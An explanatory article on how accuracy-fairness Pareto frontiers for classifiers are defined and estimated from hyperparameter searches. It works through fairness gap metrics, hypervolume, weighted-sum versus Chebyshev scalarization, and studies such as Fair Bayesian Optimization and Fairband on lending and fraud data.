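# Pareto frontiers of accuracy and group fairness, and how they are estimated from hyperparameter searches

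## Accuracy, group fairness gaps and Pareto frontiers

Lenders, employers and public agencies use machine learning models to help decide who receives a loan, a job interview or a benefit. A model can predict well overall and still treat demographic groups unequally, for example by approving far fewer women than men, or by rejecting creditworthy applicants more often in one racial group than in another. Models trained on the same data with different methods or settings differ in both accuracy and fairness. A model is on the accuracy-fairness Pareto frontier if no other model in the comparison is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The frontier is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who studied allocations in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

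These models trace a curve on a plot of prediction error against inequality between groups. A developer, auditor or regulator can use the curve to see how much a given reduction in inequality would lower accuracy. The curve is an estimate because researchers train a limited number of models and measure them on a limited number of people. Either limit can make the curve misleading.

### Classifiers, configurations and held-out data

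A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes. A lender might use one to predict whether an applicant will repay (the positive outcome) or default (the negative one). Most classifiers first compute a score for each applicant that rises with the estimated chance of repayment, and the lender approves everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate, the share of actual repayers who get approved, and the false positive rate, the share of actual defaulters who get approved. One score therefore yields many classifiers, one for each threshold.

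Training sets a model's internal parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the depth of a decision tree, the learning rate, or the learning method itself. One complete choice of hyperparameters is a configuration. In their survey *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) call the bounded set of configurations under consideration the search space. Its structure can be awkward because some hyperparameters exist only when others take particular values (the degree of a polynomial matters only if the method uses a polynomial). In most cases no formula links a configuration to the resulting model's quality, so researchers have to train the model and measure it.

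Accuracy and fairness gaps need to be measured on data that the model did not see in training, since a model can fit the peculiarities of its training data and then do worse on anyone else. Researchers usually split the data into three sets. They fit each model on the training data, compare configurations on the validation data, and use the test data only at the end, to evaluate what they have chosen. Karl and colleagues warn that any use of test data during tuning can make the final result look better than it is.

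The result from a single split can depend heavily on which records land in which part. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into k parts, or folds, and trains the same configuration k times, each time leaving out one fold and measuring the model on it. The configuration's score is the average of the k measurements, so it describes the configuration rather than any one of the k slightly different models. With 1,000 records and k = 5, each model trains on 800 records and is measured on the other 200, and every record is used for measurement exactly once. For an unbiased final evaluation, the researcher must keep the test data out of the whole procedure.

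### Three fairness gaps

Write A for a person's group (0 or 1), Y for the true outcome and Ŷ for the classifier's decision, with 1 as the positive value. The oldest of the common group criteria, demographic parity, asks for equal approval rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two alternatives that take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity asks for equal true positive rates (TPR), and equalized odds asks for equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates (FPR). Each criterion becomes a gap, with zero as the ideal, when one measures how far a classifier departs from it:

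- demographic parity gap = |Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)|
- equal opportunity gap = |TPR₀ − TPR₁|, where TPRₐ = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1)
- equalized odds gap = the larger of |TPR₀ − TPR₁| and |FPR₀ − FPR₁|, where FPRₐ = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 0)

Suppose the lender's classifier produces these results:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
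| Repayers approved | 48 | 28 |
| Defaulters approved | 8 | 3 |
| Approval rate | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The demographic parity gap is 0.25, the equal opportunity gap is 0.10 and the equalized odds gap is 0.15. Definitions vary between studies, so readers have to check them. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a widely used open-source toolkit, defines the equalized odds gap as the larger of the two differences, which is the definition used here. *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework* (Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) uses their average, which would be 0.125 for this lender.

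Some studies use the ratio of the groups' rates instead of the difference. For the lender, the ratio of approval rates is 0.31/0.56, or about 0.55. Differences and ratios can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Approval rates of 2% and 4% differ by only 0.02 but have a ratio of 0.5, while rates of 80% and 90% differ by 0.10 and have a ratio of 0.89. The ratio is popular largely because of the "four-fifths rule" of US employment law, under which a ratio below 0.8 counts as initial evidence of discrimination. According to Fairlearn's guide, the rule has no validity outside that setting, and even there a violation does not establish illegal discrimination.

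Each of these gaps is only a proxy for fairness, and people disagree about which to use. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because a lender could satisfy it by approving the same share of each group but choosing qualified applicants in one and unqualified applicants in the other. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect classifier whenever repayment rates differ between groups. The equalized odds gap avoids both problems, but it depends on the recorded outcome accurately measuring what the lender cares about. Fairlearn cautions that past discrimination can shape the records, in which case equal error rates measured against them may mean little.

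### Dominance, the frontier and its hypervolume

When models are plotted by error and fairness gap, smaller is better on both axes. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Dominance leaves many pairs of models unranked, because one has lower error and the other has a smaller gap. A search with two objectives therefore usually ends with a set of models rather than a single best one.

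Consider six models.

| Model | Error | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.12 | yes |
| B | 0.16 | 0.07 | yes |
| C | 0.17 | 0.08 | no |
| D | 0.19 | 0.03 | yes |
| E | 0.25 | 0.02 | yes |
| F | 0.18 | 0.06 | yes |

B dominates C, with less error and a smaller gap, so there is no reason to pick C if only these two quantities matter. No model dominates any of the other five, so they form the frontier. In order of increasing error they are A, B, F, D and E, and the gap falls at each step. The reduction in the gap per percentage point of added error varies widely. Moving from A to B cuts the gap by 0.05 and adds one percentage point of error, whereas moving from D to E cuts it by 0.01 and adds six. A search that minimizes a weighted sum of error and gap would never return F, even though F is on the frontier, because F lies above the straight line between B and D on a plot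 of gap against error.

To compare whole frontiers, researchers often reduce each to a single number. The most popular one, according to Karl and colleagues, is the hypervolume, which with two objectives is an area: the part of the plane that the frontier dominates, out to a fixed reference point that is worse than the models of interest. Take (0.30, 0.15) as the reference point. The area then splits into vertical strips, one for each frontier model, running from that model's error to the next model's error and from its gap up to 0.15:

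- A: 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003
- B: 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.0016
- F: 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009
- D: 0.06 × 0.12 = 0.0072
- E: 0.05 × 0.13 = 0.0065

The sum is 0.0165. C adds nothing, because everything it dominates B dominates already.

If every model on one frontier is matched or beaten by some model on another, and the two frontiers are not equivalent, the second has the larger hypervolume. But a larger hypervolume does not guarantee that a frontier is better in this sense. D alone has a hypervolume of 0.11 × 0.12 = 0.0132, more than the 0.0115 that A and B reach together, but a lender who cannot accept an error above 0.17 could not use D. Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. With the point at (0.30, 0.15), dropping E would reduce the hypervolume by 0.0005 and dropping D would reduce it by 0.0018. With the point at (0.50, 0.15), dropping E would reduce it by 0.0025, more than dropping D would.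 Karl and colleagues recommend first rescaling the objectives to run from 0 to 1, so that the one with the larger numbers does not dominate the result, and they note that much published work skips this step or improvises it.

### Three objects under one name

The five models in the example form an estimated frontier. The literature also uses "frontier" for two other objects, so readers can easily mistake this one for more than an estimate.

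The population frontier is the set of best trade-offs that a stated class of models could reach if the data distribution were known. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, define it as the smallest fairness gap that any model in the class can have with accuracy of at least ψ, for each ψ a user might demand. Both accuracy and gap are measured over the full distribution rather than a sample. The frontier depends on which models the class includes. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, allow every possible classifier, so no method can pass their frontier. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, derive their main results for linear models and note that computing a population frontier exactly would take infinite data.

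The other is the best frontier that a given search space contains. It consists of the undominated models that would result from training every configuration in the space on the data at hand and measuring each model on the entire population. This frontier may still fall well short of the population frontier, partly because the training data are limited and partly because learning methods do not directly optimize accuracy and the fairness gaps. Both change in jumps as a model's parameters change, so gradient-based methods have to minimize smooth stand-ins for them, as Taufiq and colleagues point out.

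An estimated frontier differs from both objects because the search is incomplete and the data are finite. In the example, if the researcher had stopped before trying the configuration behind D, the curve would have jumped from F to E, and a reader would have concluded that reducing the gap to 0.03 requires an error of 0.25, when 0.19 is enough. If measurement were perfect, an incomplete search could only make the trade-off look worse than it is. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, stress that search algorithms usually aren't guaranteed to find the true frontier, or all of it.

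Finite data cause problems in both training and measurement. A model trained on a small sample is worse than one trained on the whole population, and the harm may be uneven across groups. Fallah and colleagues study a single linear model that must serve two groups. They show that estimation error can raise one group's prediction error while lowering the other's, so the planner gets a model with a different trade-off from the one they chose. A small test sample also shifts the points on the plot. Taufiq and colleagues evaluated the same model on two random draws of test data from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, and obtained two different curves. One curve looked clearly worse for accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66.

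The gap is usually noisier than the overall error because it is estimated from fewer people. Suppose the test data cover 1,000 applicants, of whom 150 belong to the smaller group and 60 of those repay. An overall error of 0.15 then has a standard error of about 0.011. A true positive rate of 0.80 in the smaller group has a standard error of about 0.05, which is larger than the difference between the gaps of B and D. This noise moves points in both directions, but the frontier keeps the points that look best, so the estimated curve is biased towards optimism.

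### Why the two goals can conflict

The conflict between accuracy and fairness is clearest with demographic parity. Suppose the lender has 100 applicants in each group, and the base rates of repayment are 60% in group 0 and 40% in group 1. A perfect classifier would approve 60 people in group 0 and 40 in group 1, a demographic parity gap of 0.20. To approve 50 in each, the lender has to reject 10 repayers in group 0 and accept 10 defaulters in group 1, an error rate of 0.10 in both groups.

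No method can avoid this loss of accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under exact demographic parity the error rates of the two groups sum to at least the difference in their base rates. Within a group, the approval rate can differ from the base rate only through mistakes, so the difference is at most that group's error rate. If both groups have the same approval rate, these two differences must add up to at least the difference in base rates. If a demographic parity gap remains, the lower bound becomes the base-rate difference minus that gap, which is the form *FairSplit* (2026) uses. For the lender, tolerating a gap of 0.05 lowers the bound from 0.20 to 0.15.

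A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds, so differing base rates alone do not force a loss of accuracy. But real classifiers are imperfect, and if the features predict repayment less well in one group and nothing can raise accuracy there, the only way to equalize error rates is to do worse in the other group. Requiring demographic parity as well reduces accuracy far more. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), a classifier with exactly equal true and false positive rates across two groups with different base rates has an error of at least min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − demographic parity gap ÷ base-rate difference), where p is the overall share of positive outcomes. For the lender, p is 0.5. Halving the parity gap from 0.20 to 0.10 while keeping error rates equal means an error of at least 0.25, and closing the gap entirely means an error of 0.50, which is no better than tossing a coin.

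These results describe the frontier, and a model in use may be far from it. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied US property tax assessments, in which owners of cheaper homes tend to pay too high a share, using 26 million sales from 95% of counties. In their simulations, adding property features made assessments more accurate in most cases, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. They note that when two objectives do not conflict, the frontier shrinks to a single point. They predicted prices and measured fairness between cheap and expensive homes, so the finding does not carry over directly to yes-or-no decisions about demographic groups. It does show that researchers need to check the data for a trade-off rather than assume one.

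Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, reach a related conclusion for scores that predict a binary outcome. They assume that a score is calibrated overall, meaning that, for example, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 turn out positive. Under that assumption, a weighted sum of the differences between groups in calibration and in average score (among people with the same outcome) equals the score's mean squared error times a factor fixed by the population. That factor is the difference between a group's share of the positive cases and its share of the negative cases. A more accurate score therefore has less total unfairness. Any particular gap may still grow, because the identity constrains only the sum, in which differences in opposite directions can cancel.

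### One curve for each metric, dataset and grouping

The perfect classifier for the lender sits at (0, 0) on a plot that uses the equalized odds gap and at (0, 0.20) on one that uses demographic parity, so a dataset's frontier depends on the fairness metric chosen. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) includes curves for several fairness metrics on four standard datasets. Accuracy generally fell as fairness rose, but how steeply it fell varied with the metric and the dataset, and no metric consistently required the smallest loss of accuracy.

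The definition of the groups matters as much. With more than two groups, the demographic parity gap is usually the difference between the highest and lowest approval rates, so a very small group with an extreme rate can determine its size alone. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) adjusted decision thresholds by group in 14 model-dataset pairs that began with a demographic parity gap above 0.2. The adjustment did not help in five of them, but each of those five results reversed when Narla either required a minimum group size or fitted the thresholds on held-out data.

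Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, isolated the effect of evaluation choices using US census data on public health insurance coverage, with race as the protected attribute. They kept the trained model fixed and varied how they scored it. They compared racial groups separately or merged the smaller ones into one minority group, kept or dropped groups that the training data had left out, and evaluated on the whole sample or on part of it, such as Los Angeles or citizens only. The same model's equalized odds gap differed greatly across these choices, and they warn that a developer could use this to present a discriminating model as fair without retraining it.

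## To 2021: from one fairness penalty to tuning every hyperparameter

Early accuracy-fairness curves usually came from a single learning method. Researchers added a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that training minimizes, trained the model at several strengths of the penalty, and joined the resulting points. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, did this on six datasets with two simple methods: linear regression, which predicts a number, and logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For each of a series of values of λ, they found the model that minimized

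prediction loss + λ × unfairness + γ × size of the model's weights

The last term is ordinary regularization, which discourages a model from fitting the peculiarities of its training data. The unfairness term compares people from different groups whose true outcomes are similar, and it grows with the difference between the model's predictions for them. At λ = 0, the unfairness term has no effect. As λ increased, the models on all six datasets approached a constant prediction for everyone, which is perfectly fair by this measure but useless for telling people apart.

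The curves differed a good deal between datasets. With a penalty that counts every difference between paired individuals, accuracy fell at a roughly steady rate on four of them as unfairness was reduced. On COMPAS and a dataset of Taiwanese credit card users, the first reductions in unfairness caused almost no loss of accuracy, but the loss rose sharply beyond some point.

The curves also depended on the tuning of γ, a setting unrelated to fairness. Berk and colleagues also tried a group penalty, which lets differences in opposite directions cancel. For any given model the group penalty can't exceed the individual one, so it should reduce accuracy less, but on COMPAS and the credit card data it sometimes reduced accuracy more. Their explanation is that the group penalty overfits more easily, so cross-validation tended to select a larger γ.

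Researchers still draw curves in this way. The 2025 curves in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* also come from varying a single λ.

### Why a weighted sum misses model F

Adding λ times unfairness to the loss is the simplest kind of scalarization, which means combining several objectives into one score so that an ordinary search can optimize it. Take the six models from the earlier example and score each one by error + λ × gap, where the lowest score wins:

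| λ | Winner | Error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | A | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 to 0.75 | B | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 to 6 | D | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| above 6 | E | 0.25 | 0.02 |

No value of λ makes F (error 0.18, gap 0.06) the best choice. F has 0.02 more error than B and a gap only 0.01 smaller, so it beats B only if λ is above 2. It has 0.01 less error than D but a gap 0.03 larger, so it beats D only if λ is below one third.

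On a plot of gap against error, all points with the same score lie on a straight line whose slope is set by λ. Minimizing the score means sliding that line as far towards the origin as it can go while still touching a model. The line can end only at models where the frontier bulges towards the origin. F lies in a dent, above the straight line from B to D. At F's error of 0.18, that line has a gap of 0.043, while F's gap is 0.06, so no choice of λ selects F. A frontier without dents is called convex, and each model on a convex frontier can be reached with some choice of λ.

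The table also shows that evenly spaced weights do not produce evenly spaced models. A researcher who tried λ = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would get model D all five times.

Chebyshev scalarization uses the larger of two weighted shortfalls instead of a sum:

score = max{w₁ × (error − best error), w₂ × (gap − best gap)}

The best error in the example is A's 0.15 and the best gap is E's 0.02. With w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 3, the scores are:

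| Model | 4 × (error − 0.15) | 3 × (gap − 0.02) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| F | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

F now has the lowest score. Every model on a frontier, dented or not, gets the lowest Chebyshev score under some choice of weights. But the score depends only on the larger of the two terms, so a dominated model can tie for first place. A seventh model with an error of 0.18 and a gap of 0.05 would dominate F, yet both would score 0.12.

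The lender does not need F if it may decide at random. Suppose it uses B for a random third of applicants and D for the rest. Its expected error is 0.18, the same as F's, and its gap is at most 0.043, which is smaller than F's. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) uses such mixtures in a proof. When a fairness measure is linear in the decision probabilities, a mixture of two classifiers has the weighted average of their fairness values, so allowing mixtures makes the frontier convex.

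But a randomized lender might approve an applicant on Monday and refuse the same applicant on Tuesday, and many institutions could not defend that. A lender that has to use one model and can tolerate a gap of 0.06 should choose F. A weighted-sum search would lead it to D, which has more error. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives a small example with three undominated policies, where the weighted sum misses the one with the highest value. A Chebyshev score finds all three.

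### Neural networks, gradients and stand-ins

Wei and Niethammer (2021) pointed out in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* that almost all methods that build fairness into training minimize a weighted sum, so these methods can all miss models in a dent in the frontier. Wei and Niethammer instead trained neural networks on the Chebyshev score. They first rescaled prediction loss and unfairness to a common range so that the weights wouldn't mostly reflect the units. They measured unfairness as the estimated effect of group membership on the prediction, among people whose other features are about equally common in either group.

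They ran three tasks: predicting high income in the Adult dataset (US census records from 1994) with gender as the protected attribute, the same with race, and predicting reoffending with race. For each task they trained networks with 15 weights on each of 100 random splits of the data, 1,500 networks in all. For comparison they trained another 1,500 by an adversarial method, in which a second network tries to guess a person's group from the classifier's predictions and the classifier's loss rises when the guesses are good. These are the numbers of undominated networks:

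| Method | Adult, gender | Adult, race | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | 44 | 33 | 89 |
| Adversarial | 13 | 9 | 27 |

The comparison is weaker evidence for Chebyshev scalarization than it looks, because the two methods also use different fairness penalties. Wei and Niethammer scored both methods by the fairness measure used to train their own networks. A weighted sum of their loss and penalty would have been the natural control. Counting undominated models is also a crude test, since one excellent model can dominate dozens of others.

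They report that most of the 1,500 networks were dominated, probably because neural networks can't be optimized exactly, and that many different weights led to nearly identical networks. *A Hybrid 2-stage Neural Optimization for Pareto Front Extraction* (2021) less convincingly faults the method for assuming that the objectives sum to a constant; the Chebyshev formula requires only that the weights be positive.

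*Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning* (Liu and Vicente, 2020) uses a stochastic multi-gradient method that needs no preset weights. The method starts with a list of five random logistic regression models. In each round, it does several short training runs from every model on the list, following a direction that combines the gradients of both objectives. Each training step uses a random batch of data, so repeated runs from the same model produce different models. The method then deletes every dominated model. It stops once the list passes 1,500 models or the number of steps reaches a limit.

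On Adult, with gender as the protected attribute, the resulting curve reached a demographic parity gap of almost zero with a loss of about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Liu and Vicente compared it with an older approach that minimizes prediction loss under a cap on unfairness, repeated for many caps. Between 70% and 80% of the older approach's models were dominated. The remaining models were slightly better individually than those from the new method but less evenly spread along the curve. For equal opportunity on COMPAS, the older approach produced no reasonable curve, because the function used in place of the gap was not convex in the model's weights and the solver could not handle it.

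Another weakness of such stand-ins is that driving one to zero may still leave a gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the most accurate COMPAS model made wrong predictions for 35% of black defendants and 17.5% of white defendants. The model whose stand-in was zero still made wrong predictions for 28% and 23%. A hyperparameter search doesn't need a stand-in because it trains each model in the usual way, measures the actual gap on validation data, and uses that measurement to decide what to try next.

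### Untuned baselines, and a misleading success

For *FairPrep* (2019), Schelter, He and colleagues read the code of an influential benchmark by Friedler and colleagues that compared fairness methods with standard classifiers. They found that the benchmark tuned the fairness methods but left the standard classifiers at their default settings, even when it applied corrections before or after training them. It also chose hyperparameters by their results on the test data. A fairness method could therefore look better or worse than it was, depending on how well the default settings suited the data.

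Schelter and colleagues tested how much tuning matters with 1,344 runs on the German credit dataset, which covers 1,000 people. They trained logistic regression and decision tree models, each with default settings and with settings chosen by five-fold cross-validation, and combined them with several fairness corrections under 16 random seeds. In many combinations, the tuned models were more accurate and their fairness varied less between data splits. Schelter and colleagues suggest that a lack of tuning may explain why the earlier benchmark reported very unstable fairness results across splits. However, they could not reproduce the benchmark's results directly, and one dataset of 1,000 people is limited evidence for a general claim.

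Their tuning aimed at accuracy alone. In *Software Engineering for Fairness*, Chakraborty, Xia and colleagues (2019) made fairness an explicit goal of tuning, and believed they were the first software engineers to do so. They searched four ordinary hyperparameters of logistic regression, including regularization strength, for settings that did well on four measures: recall (the true positive rate), the false positive rate and two fairness gaps.

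On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, the equal opportunity gap fell from 0.49 to 0.05. Recall fell from 0.42 to 0.04, so the tuned model missed 96% of high earners, though Chakraborty and colleagues call this damage minor. The gap shrank because the model labelled hardly anyone a high earner, the same near-constant prediction that Berk and colleagues reached with a large λ. The effects were milder on COMPAS with race, where the gap fell from 0.34 to 0.23, recall stayed at 0.52 and the false positive rate rose from 0.28 to 0.31. The same search changed nothing when it tuned a decision tree on Adult.

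### Bayesian optimization with a fairness constraint

A search needs a rule for choosing the next configuration. Random search chooses without using earlier results. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model that takes little compute, called the surrogate, to the configurations already tried and uses it to predict the results of untried ones. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

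The search uses these two numbers to compute the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the new configuration would beat the best result so far, counting any outcome that doesn't beat it as zero. A configuration can score well because its predicted result is good, or because the prediction is so uncertain that the actual result might be good.

Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, added a limit ε on the fairness gap. A second Gaussian process predicts the gap, and the search picks the configuration x with the highest value of

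expected improvement in error at x × probability that the gap at x is at most ε

Suppose one candidate has an expected improvement of 0.010 but only a 20% chance of meeting the limit, and another has an expected improvement of 0.004 and a 90% chance. The products are 0.0020 and 0.0036, so the search trains the second candidate. It then adds the measured error and gap to its records, refits both surrogates and chooses again. The search measures improvement relative to the best model found so far that meets the limit. Until it finds such a model, it chooses the configuration most likely to meet the limit.

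The limit avoids the problem with F. Among the six example models, D, E and F have gaps of at most 0.06, and F has the lowest error of the three, so a search with ε = 0.06 can return it. But each search uses only one limit, so anyone who wants a curve must repeat the search with many limits.

Perrone and colleagues tested the method on Adult, German credit and COMPAS with four kinds of model, repeating each experiment ten times. When they tuned random forests (averages of many decision trees) on Adult and limited the demographic parity gap to 0.05, their method found a good fair model five times faster than random search. In one plotted run, ordinary Bayesian optimization kept trying accurate but unfair configurations and never met the limit. Random search met it only with a model no more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone.

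They also compared their method, applied to a linear model, with methods designed to produce fair linear models. All had to keep the demographic parity gap to 0.1 or less, and each got 100 tuning steps. These are the errors of the best models that met the limit:

| Method | Adult | German credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness constraint during training (FERM) | 0.164 | 0.185 | 0.285 |
| Constrained Bayesian optimization | 0.175 | 0.196 | 0.307 |
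| Rebalancing the training data (SMOTE) | 0.178 | 0.206 | 0.321 |
| Covariance constraint (Zafar) | 0.187 | 0.272 | 0.411 |
| Adversarial training | 0.237 | 0.227 | 0.327 |

Tuning ordinary hyperparameters came second on all three datasets, behind a method that works only for certain models and one definition of fairness. The errors were measured on the same validation data that guided the search, so all of them are probably somewhat too low. Perrone and colleagues also improved the covariance and adversarial methods by tuning them with their search, so tuning can be combined with special fairness methods.

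Perrone and colleagues compared their method with searches for the whole frontier. Those searches found a better frontier overall but worse models within the fairness limit, because they used much of their budget on models that exceeded the limit. The rest of the frontier is of little use to someone who has to meet a limit set by regulation.

### Regularization and fairness

Ordinary hyperparameters are not designed to control fairness, so it is not obvious why tuning them should change it. To find out why, Perrone and colleagues trained 1,000 random configurations for each pairing of learning method and dataset. They then used a statistical technique called fANOVA to estimate how much of the variation in the demographic parity gap was due to each hyperparameter. The hyperparameters that control regularization generally mattered most. These were the maximum tree depth in random forests and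 the strength of the penalty on large weights in the linear model. When they fixed the most important hyperparameter at its default value, fewer configurations met the fairness limit.

Suppose, for example, that a linear model takes group membership as an input with weight w, and that membership is unrelated to the other inputs. Switching a person's group then changes their score by w, so the decision changes only for people whose score is within w of the threshold. Stronger regularization shrinks w and leaves fewer such people. If other inputs reveal the group, their weights matter in the same way.

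fANOVA measures how much a setting matters, though not in which direction, and Perrone and colleagues offer their explanation as a conjecture. They also note where it leads in the extreme. Unlimited regularization shrinks every weight to zero, and the model then gives everybody the same prediction. That satisfies every common group criterion, so a small gap alone does not show that regularization has made a useful model fairer. On Adult, predicting a low income for everyone already has an accuracy of about 0.76.

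### Hyperband and Fairband

Bayesian optimization usually trains each configuration in full. Successive halving saves time by giving many configurations a little training data, discarding the worse half, doubling the data for the rest, and repeating until one remains. It relies on early rankings roughly predicting final ones. The user also has to choose whether to start with many configurations on very little data or a few on more.

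Hyperband avoids that choice by running several such contests, called brackets. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, used brackets that keep roughly the best third at each stage. Each cell gives the number of configurations in training and the share of the training data they get:

| Bracket | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
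|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 on 1.2% | 27 on 3.7% | 9 on 11% | 3 on 33% | 1 on 100% |
| 2 | 34 on 3.7% | 11 on 11% | 3 on 33% | 1 on 100% | |
| 3 | 15 on 11% | 5 on 33% | 1 on 100% | | |
| 4 | 8 on 33% | 2 on 100% | | | |
| 5 | 5 on 100% | | | | |

One full run tries 143 configurations and trains 206 models. Random search could fully train only about 21 to 24 for the same budget.

The fairness-aware version, Fairband, changes only the ranking. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, ranked models by

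α × performance + (1 − α) × fairness

with both measures running from 0 to 1 and higher values better. This is a weighted sum, now applied to finished models instead of to the training of one model. They used the same score to make fairness-aware versions of random search and of TPE, a Bayesian method that copes well with hyperparameters that exist only for some learning methods. They preferred this route to post-processing partly because separate thresholds require knowing each applicant's group at the moment of decision.

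For users with no view on α, a variant called FB-auto recalculates it at every stage:

α = 0.5 × (average fairness − average performance) + 0.5

If the models at some stage average 0.3 on fairness and 0.7 on performance, α becomes 0.3 and fairness gets the greater weight. The rule steers the search towards whichever measure has the lower average, and the changing weight makes the search cover more of the frontier than a fixed weight would.

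The α this rule gives depends on how the user expresses fairness. Suppose the average performance is 0.6 and a typical model wrongly rejects 2% of one group and 8% of another. If fairness is the ratio of those rates, it is 0.25 and α is about 0.33. If fairness is one minus their difference, it is 0.94 and α is 0.67. The larger weight would therefore move from one objective to the other, even though the models are the same.

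### The bank-fraud study

Cruz and colleagues tried these tuners on more than 500,000 real applications to open a bank account, collected over six months. About one application in a hundred was fraudulent. The bank wanted to catch as much fraud as possible while wrongly flagging at most 5% of legitimate applicants, so the researchers measured performance as recall at that limit. They measured fairness as the lowest false positive rate of any age group divided by the highest, so 100% means that legitimate applicants in every age group were equally likely to be turned away.

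The search covered five model types: logistic regression, decision trees, random forests, neural networks and LightGBM, a widely used method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. It also covered their hyperparameters and the share of fraud cases in the training sample. Every tuner had the same budget and ran 15 times. The table gives the average results in percent:

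| Tuner | Recall, validation | Recall, test | Fairness, validation | Fairness, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB-auto | 61.7 | 64.0 | 68.1 | 74.2 |
| Fairband, α = 0.5 | 50.7 | 52.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| Fair random search | 60.4 | 62.6 | 64.1 | 68.6 |
| Fair TPE | 55.7 | 59.2 | 76.9 | 80.0 |
| Hyperband | 68.4 | 68.4 | 32.3 | 35.2 |
| Random search | 67.8 | 68.1 | 42.2 | 45.0 |
| TPE | 68.7 | 68.5 | 30.5 | 33.7 |

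In the main result, FB-auto scored 74.2% on fairness on the test data, compared with 35.2% for plain Hyperband, a relative increase of 111%. Recall was 64.0% instead of 68.4%, a relative decrease of 6%. A fairness ratio of 35% means that one age group's legitimate applicants were turned away almost three times as often as another's. At 74%, they were turned away about a third more often. Cruz and colleagues calculate that the bank would approve 411 more legitimate older applicants a month. It would also miss about 4 more of every 100 frauds.

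The percentage gain in fairness depends heavily on the baseline. FB-auto's gain is 65% over plain random search. In the 2020 version of the study, Cruz and colleagues reported a gain of 71% over Hyperband for 9% less recall. FB-auto's fairness was nearly the same in that version (74.9) as in 2021, but Hyperband's was 43.9 in 2020 and 35.2 in 2021. A tuner that ignores fairness can end up with a wide range of fairness values, so the absolute figures are a better guide than the percentage gain.

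Fairness was higher on the test data than on the validation data for all seven tuners, including the three that ignored it. The test applications were probably easier on this measure, so the table gives little evidence of whether models selected on validation data stay fair on new data. Fairness carried over less well on smaller public datasets. In the 2020 study, FB-auto's fairness on COMPAS fell from 97.0 on validation data to 41.6 on test data. Cruz and colleagues attribute the drop to the dataset's small size and a very strict limit on false positives.

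Both studies found large differences in fairness among models of similar accuracy. On the Adult dataset, one model was 44.8% fairer than the most accurate model and only 0.8% less accurate. *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries* (2022) later searched for both the fairest and the least fair configurations at each accuracy, so that developers could document the combinations to avoid.

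### Are these frontiers mostly convex?

A weighted sum can reach every model on a frontier only if the frontier is convex, and Cruz and colleagues justify their score by observing that accuracy-fairness frontiers are "most often convex". They judged this from the appearance of three plots, for the fraud data, COMPAS and a dataset of school funding requests, each based on 10,000 configurations. The models that their tuners selected provide no further evidence, because a weighted sum with a fixed α would return models from the bulging parts of the frontier whatever its overall shape.

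Theory supports the claim in some settings. If users may choose at random between classifiers, and fairness is measured as a difference between rates, the best achievable frontier is convex by the mixing argument. Fallah and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression without randomness. They show that the set of achievable error pairs for the two groups is convex, and that if the groups also meet a balance condition, minimizing weighted sums of their errors traces the whole frontier.

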